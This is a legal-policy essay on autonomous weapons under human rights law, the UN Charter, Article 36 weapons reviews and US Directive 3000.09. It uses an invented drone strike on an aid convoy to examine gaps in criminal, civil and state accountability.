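Maya Brehm took up human rights law again in 2017, in the Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* (Briefing No. 9). Brehm used court decisions about other weapons and autonomous systems to work out where and when states may use autonomous weapons, and what procedures they must follow when planning their use, during it and afterwards.

The Human Rights Committee then addressed the weapons in General Comment 36 (2019), its interpretation of the right to life. It said that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or peace, unless their use has been established to conform with that right. This puts the burden of proof on the state but leaves open whether a state could meet it. General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, is firmer. Police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly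 if the weapons can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. That wording may not cover an autonomous gas dispenser, but the standard Kiai and Heyns proposed in 2016 would, because it requires officers at assemblies to "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

The 2025 Human Rights Watch report adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy to the three subjects of the 2014 study, which were life, remedy and dignity. Assembly is a concrete concern because peaceful protesters wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons, and a crowd may contain a few violent people whose acts police must not attribute to the rest. Discrimination matters because a system can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group, such as people with disabilities whose movements the software misreads. The privacy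 argument is weaker because it assumes that developers would probably need mass surveillance to build and train these systems, when some could perhaps use staged footage for training.

Better engineering cannot answer the objection based on dignity. In 2014 Human Rights Watch argued that a machine should not decide to end a life because it cannot comprehend a life's value. Heyns called this kind of consideration overriding, however technically competent the machine is. One can reply that a panicking officer does not reflect on the value of a life either, and that the victim dies in both cases. The Covenant also treats dignity as the source of rights, without setting a separate test that a court could apply to a weapon. The argument is still stronger in policing than in war, because police law already requires somebody to consider the individual before using force.

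The best-known police cases involve remote control. In 2016 police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. In 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations, but reversed itself a week later after protests. A person made the decision to kill in Dallas, and would have done so under the San Francisco policy. With an autonomous weapon, as Heyns (2017) put it, people are "psychologically" as well as physically absent, because nobody decides on the spot to fire.

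Diplomats have given these issues less attention than the use of autonomous weapons in war. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, note that states have debated new rules within international humanitarian law (IHL) for over a decade. Heyns warned in 2016 of a "protection gap" if the UN Human Rights Council did not address these weapons in domestic policing, because other UN bodies do not.

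### Force between states

A state that sends an autonomous weapon abroad to kill a suspect must also comply with the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. If the state where the strike takes place consents to it, the strike does not breach that ban, but the killing must still be lawful under human rights law or, in an armed conflict, IHL.

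The briefing deals briefly with force on foreign territory. It says the ban on using force and the exceptions to it apply whatever the weapon, in response to the worry that lower risk to soldiers makes war easier to start. This is legally correct, and Alston's analysis of drones indicates how little room the exceptions leave. A state that strikes before an attack has to show that the need was immediate and overwhelming, and that it had no other means and no time to deliberate. That would be hard to show for a weapon that circles over a foreign town for days until it detects a matching target.

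Fear of casualties restrains governments from using force even when their lawyers approve it, and the worry is that they will use force more often when they have less to fear. In a 2013 report on drones, also excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Heyns wrote that fewer losses may loosen political constraints at home, especially because governments can easily keep the details of strikes from the public. Alston feared that officials would also be tempted to interpret the legal limits too broadly. Enforcement is weak against the states most likely to stretch those limits. The United States, Russia and China are all developing autonomous weapons, and each can veto Security Council action against itself.

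The record of drone strikes is consistent with the worry that lower risk makes governments more willing to use force, but it doesn't prove it. The first credibly reported CIA drone killing took place in Yemen in November 2002, and by 2010 more than 120 strikes had been reported since then. Nobody knows how many of those the United States would have carried out with piloted aircraft or commandos. Lower risk might also persuade a government to join a lawful mission to stop a massacre. Autonomous weapons would make force even easier to use, because remotely piloted drones still need trained crews, and a government has a limited number of them.

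## Legal review before use and accountability after harm

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The duty also covers new methods of using old weapons. A state that buys a drone abroad must do its own review, since the seller may be bound by different treaties.

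### What reviewers examine

Reviewers are mostly military lawyers, sometimes working with engineers and doctors. They look at the weapon's design, test results and intended use. They first check the treaties that ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. If none applies, they turn to the general rules, especially those against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons. They can approve the weapon, refuse it, or approve it on conditions. For example, if a drone is lawful over an empty desert but not in a town, the approval would need to limit where commanders may use it.

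Weizmann's briefing applies the general rule against unnecessary suffering to the munition, because a bullet causes the same wound whether a soldier or software fires it. It applies the other general rule, against indiscriminate effects, to the system that recognises targets. If an army has already approved a missile, its reviewers can therefore concentrate on the software that aims it.

The briefing also notes that one treaty already sets conditions for a kind of autonomous weapon. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but Article 2 exempts some that search for their own targets. An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. These conditions limit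 how many explosives fall and how many stay dangerous on the ground. They do not require the sensor to distinguish an army truck from a bus, so reviewers still have to examine whether it can do so under the general rules.

The Martens Clause is harder to apply. Named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, it protects people in cases that no treaty covers, by appeal to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch wants reviewers to consider it because many people find killing by machine repugnant. Michael Schmitt argued in an early reply to the group that the clause applies only where treaties leave gaps, and that treaties already regulate how armies use these weapons. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the clause had proved effective in dealing with fast-changing military technology, but the court did not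 declare nuclear weapons illegal on that ground. A reviewer is unlikely to reject a weapon because of the clause alone.

### Whether every state must review

The United States, Israel and India have not joined Additional Protocol I. Some participants in the CCW talks have argued that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires them to review weapons anyway. One argument is that a state may not use unlawful weapons, so it has to find out which ones are unlawful.

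Customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they think the law demands it, and there is little evidence of one. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, wrote that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process, though more than 170 had joined the protocol. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, before the protocol existed, but a state can do that as a matter of policy, without thinking the law requires it. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation said at the CCW expert group in 2026 that some states outside the protocol review weapons effectively while some parties to it have no review procedure.

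The same delegation said that paragraph 39 of the group's draft largely reflects the duty in Article 36. If states adopted the draft as a binding instrument and kept that paragraph, the argument about custom would no longer matter for those that joined, but the duty would still have the weaknesses of Article 36. The group agreed on its text in September, though The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that it was not yet public.

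### Where review breaks down

Reviewers can observe a weapon's behaviour in only a tiny share of the situations it may meet. If twenty conditions, such as rain, smoke, jamming or a crowd, can each be present or absent, they combine in 1,048,576 ways, and 10,000 different trials would cover less than 1% of them. Statistics help only a little. If a weapon makes no wrong strike in 300 independent trials, reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 faultless trials. These estimates apply only if the trials resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon, and an enemy trying to fool the sensor will deliberately create conditions that differ from the trials.

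Outsiders usually cannot check the result of a legal review. In the 2013 report excerpted in the ICRC's casebook, Heyns described the process as "internal introspection, not external inspection". States have no duty to publish a review or even to admit that one took place, and no international body oversees the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when a reporter asked the Pentagon about its own procedure, a spokesperson would not comment on any particular weapon. The campaign group Article 36 found no evidence that national reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service, but this is weak evidence that none had, because a state would probably keep a refusal secret too.

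The timing of the review is also a problem. Lawyers who join at the study stage can change the design cheaply, but they have nothing to test. By the time the software is finished and they can see what it does, the army has been funding it for years, and rejecting it would waste that money.

The briefing cites a proposal by Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, who oppose a ban, that states should publish their policies and share best practice (*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2014). This would help states that have no review procedure. But two states could follow the same procedure and reach opposite answers, because no legal rule sets how much human control a weapon needs.

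Software updates have also become a growing problem for Article 36 reviews since 2014. Article 36 suits weapons that stay the same after review, such as rifles, but engineers now retrain target-recognition software on new images after an army has put it into service, sometimes because the enemy has repainted its vehicles. A retrained model can do better on the new images and worse on something it used to recognise. Lawyers cannot keep up in wartime if they must review every update as a new weapon, but without further reviews the army will soon be using software they have not assessed.

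### The American rules

The United States has tried to address this problem through procedure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the second version of Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers complete a preliminary review for the first approval and a full one for the second. Supervised defensive guns remain exempt from senior approval but still need a legal review.

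Under the directive, an approved weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. Its owners must also monitor for changes that call for more testing. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Both demands make sense, but they are in tension, and officials must interpret the key word, "substantially".

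In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval. The waiver clause does not cover the separate paragraph that requires a legal review of every purchase or modification, so on a plain reading that review is still required. Under a provision enacted for the 2026 budget year, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must now notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver and give its reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. Its reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons must now cover legal reviews too.

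It is unclear how often anyone uses the senior procedure. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense. The publication also judged that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how he would reduce those risks if the revision shortened testing or left operators less room for judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement is publicly known, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to American policy.

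Yearly revision suits a fast-moving technology, but it also makes the safeguards easier to remove. Some senators want to prevent the Pentagon from changing part of them on its own. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

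### A strike nobody foresaw

Even a thorough review will miss some faults. In an invented case, an army buys a drone that targets one model of mobile radar. It makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials. Reviewers approve it for use away from towns, for an hour at most. A major launches it within those limits over farmland where surveillance has shown no civilians. An aid convoy then takes an unannounced detour into the area. Low sun on a wet tarpaulin, combined with interference from a telephone mast, causes the software to mistake the convoy for a radar, and the drone kills nine people. Nobody in the army or at the manufacturer knew of the flaw.

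Prosecutors would look first at individuals. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. The major did neither. Some courts accept less than intent. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But the major did not ignore a known risk either.

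Schmitt and Thurnher answer the claim that there is an accountability gap by pointing out that a human always programs the system and decides to use it. A programmer who set the drone to attack aid convoys would be guilty, and so would a commander who found out and let it fly. This is right, but it covers only people who intended harm or tolerated it. The programmer in this case wrote ordinary code with a bug, perhaps years before the war.

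Command responsibility does not solve the problem of the missing intent. A superior is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers would treat the machine like a subordinate, but a drone cannot form an intention, so it commits no crime for which the major could be liable, and the major cannot punish it. Sassòli instead treats the commander as directly responsible, as a soldier is for firing a mortar. On that view, a commander has to understand how the weapon works, and ignorance of the software is itself a fault. But the major knew what the reviewers knew, so this view does not lead to a conviction here.

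The manufacturer could be prosecuted in some countries, but not at the International Criminal Court, which tries only natural persons. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, and one of his managers. The firm itself was not on trial, and the prosecution had to prove that the two men knew what the gas was for. Hilary Stauffer examined corporate liability as another path to accountability in a chapter of the 2018 Brill book in which Weizmann wrote on drones. Corporate liability would become a serious prospect if the company's engineers had seen the tarpaulin fault in a test and hidden it from the army, because prosecutors would then have evidence of knowledge, concealment and a motive.

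The families could bring a civil suit without proving criminal intent, but they would have to show that a defect in the drone or someone's carelessness caused the deaths. A court might dismiss the suit before they had the chance. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because American law bars claims that arise from combat, and the court extended that protection to the contractors. Another US rule often protects a manufacturer that built what the government specified and warned it of known dangers. Foreign courts are little help because a state generally has immunity there for what its forces do in war.

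### When the state is responsible

The *Vincennes* families eventually received money because Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million for the relatives and no admission of legal liability. The case shows that a claim between states can succeed where private suits fail, if a government is willing to bring it.

To hold a state responsible, a claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it broke an international obligation. Attribution is easy to show here because Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do. The claimant generally does not have to prove anyone's intent. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that British soldiers who shot three IRA members in Gibraltar honestly believed they had to fire.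 It still found a violation of the right to life because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly. Similarly, if the army had never tested the drone in low sun, without good reason, the state could be responsible for failing to take precautions even if no individual was convicted.

Proving a breach is harder on the original facts. The rules on proportionality and precautions depend on what the attacker expected and what was feasible, and the attacker here expected no civilians and took care. A court might find that the state broke no rule of IHL. State responsibility therefore applies in many cases where criminal law does not, but in some accidents neither applies.

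If there was a breach, the state might plead force majeure. This defence excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply, as when a storm pushes a military aircraft into foreign airspace. The drone is different, because the army chose to release a weapon it could not recall. The defence is also unavailable to a state that caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. An army that launches the drone after reading its error rate in a test report has probably accepted that risk.

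### How large the gap is

Heyns told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that if a weapon's nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for its consequences, its use should count as unlawful. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument, and repeated in 2025 that victims' right to a remedy is at stake. But no rule of IHL requires that someone be guilty of a crime whenever a civilian is killed. If a pilot drops a bomb with a faulty fin and it kills a family, nobody goes to prison. The argument therefore does not show that autonomous weapons are illegal as a class under existing law.

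It is more persuasive about a narrower set of cases. A court can convict a soldier who deliberately shoots someone who is surrendering. But if a drone kills that person because it cannot recognise surrender, it has replaced the one person whose state of mind would have made the killing a crime. The person who launched the drone may not have had such a victim in mind.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish when an army uses many weapons. If one launch in a thousand hits civilians and an army launches 5,000 drones, whoever approves the programme can expect about five such strikes. Each officer, however, sees a risk of 0.1% per launch, and none knows that their own launch will kill civilians. Criminal law is mostly applied to one attack at a time, so it is poorly suited to harm that is close to certain across a whole programme. The Department of Defense has named officials who approve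 a weapon, and its directive defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels". Those officials could be asked what level they accepted, but that would be far from proving a crime.

Schmitt and Thurnher, like Sassòli, are therefore right that a commander who launches a weapon knowing it is unsuited to a town can be held accountable, as can a manufacturer that hides a defect. But critics are right that a death can look unlawful even when everyone involved acted honestly, leaving no one to convict. Such cases will be more common if states allow less predictable weapons into service.

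### Proposed remedies

The briefing sets out several ways to narrow the accountability gap. The most direct is to bar deployment when a weapon's behaviour is neither foreseeable nor under effective human control. The wrongful act is then the launch, and a court can examine what the commander knew at that moment, which is easier than finding intent behind a machine's choice of target. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is similar but stricter. Neither rule would have stopped the radar drone, which looked predictable in 3,000 trials. Violating a ban on deployment would also be a crime only if states made it one, with recklessness as the mental element.

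States could agree on standards of due diligence, which Sassòli also discusses. These would set how much testing a weapon needs, what an officer must know before using it, and when a fault obliges an army to ground the whole fleet. A rule on grounding would matter a great deal after the convoy strike. The first nine deaths were unforeseeable, but a general who sent the same drones out the next morning could not claim that further deaths were unforeseeable too.

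Heyns suggested in 2013 that someone could accept responsibility before an army uses the weapon, or that the law could split responsibility among several people. Both work well for compensation. A state could promise to pay for any civilian its drones kill by mistake, without a finding of fault, and recover part of the money from the manufacturer. But criminal law punishes people for their own acts and state of mind, and neither arrangement can replace those. An officer who signs a form does not become guilty of a killing that the officer neither intended nor could foresee, and a programmer who is assigned a fifth of the blame may be punished for what a commander did.

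Any division of liability should also depend on who actually controls the weapon. The White House memorandum of June 2026 says that commanders remain accountable, and tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer bound by that rule has a good argument that it should not pay for a fault that it could have fixed but was not allowed to. The state would then have to accept more of the liability because it had taken that control.

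Heyns also wanted a review of recorded footage after every lethal use, whoever the victim was. Recordings would help investigators, as they do in policing, and in this case would show whether the major kept to the approved area. They would be hardest to get from the kind of weapon used here, because a drone that dives into its target destroys its own recorder, and without a radio link it can't send footage back. A state could require the drone to transmit its last images before impact, but the enemy could jam the signal or use it to locate the drone.
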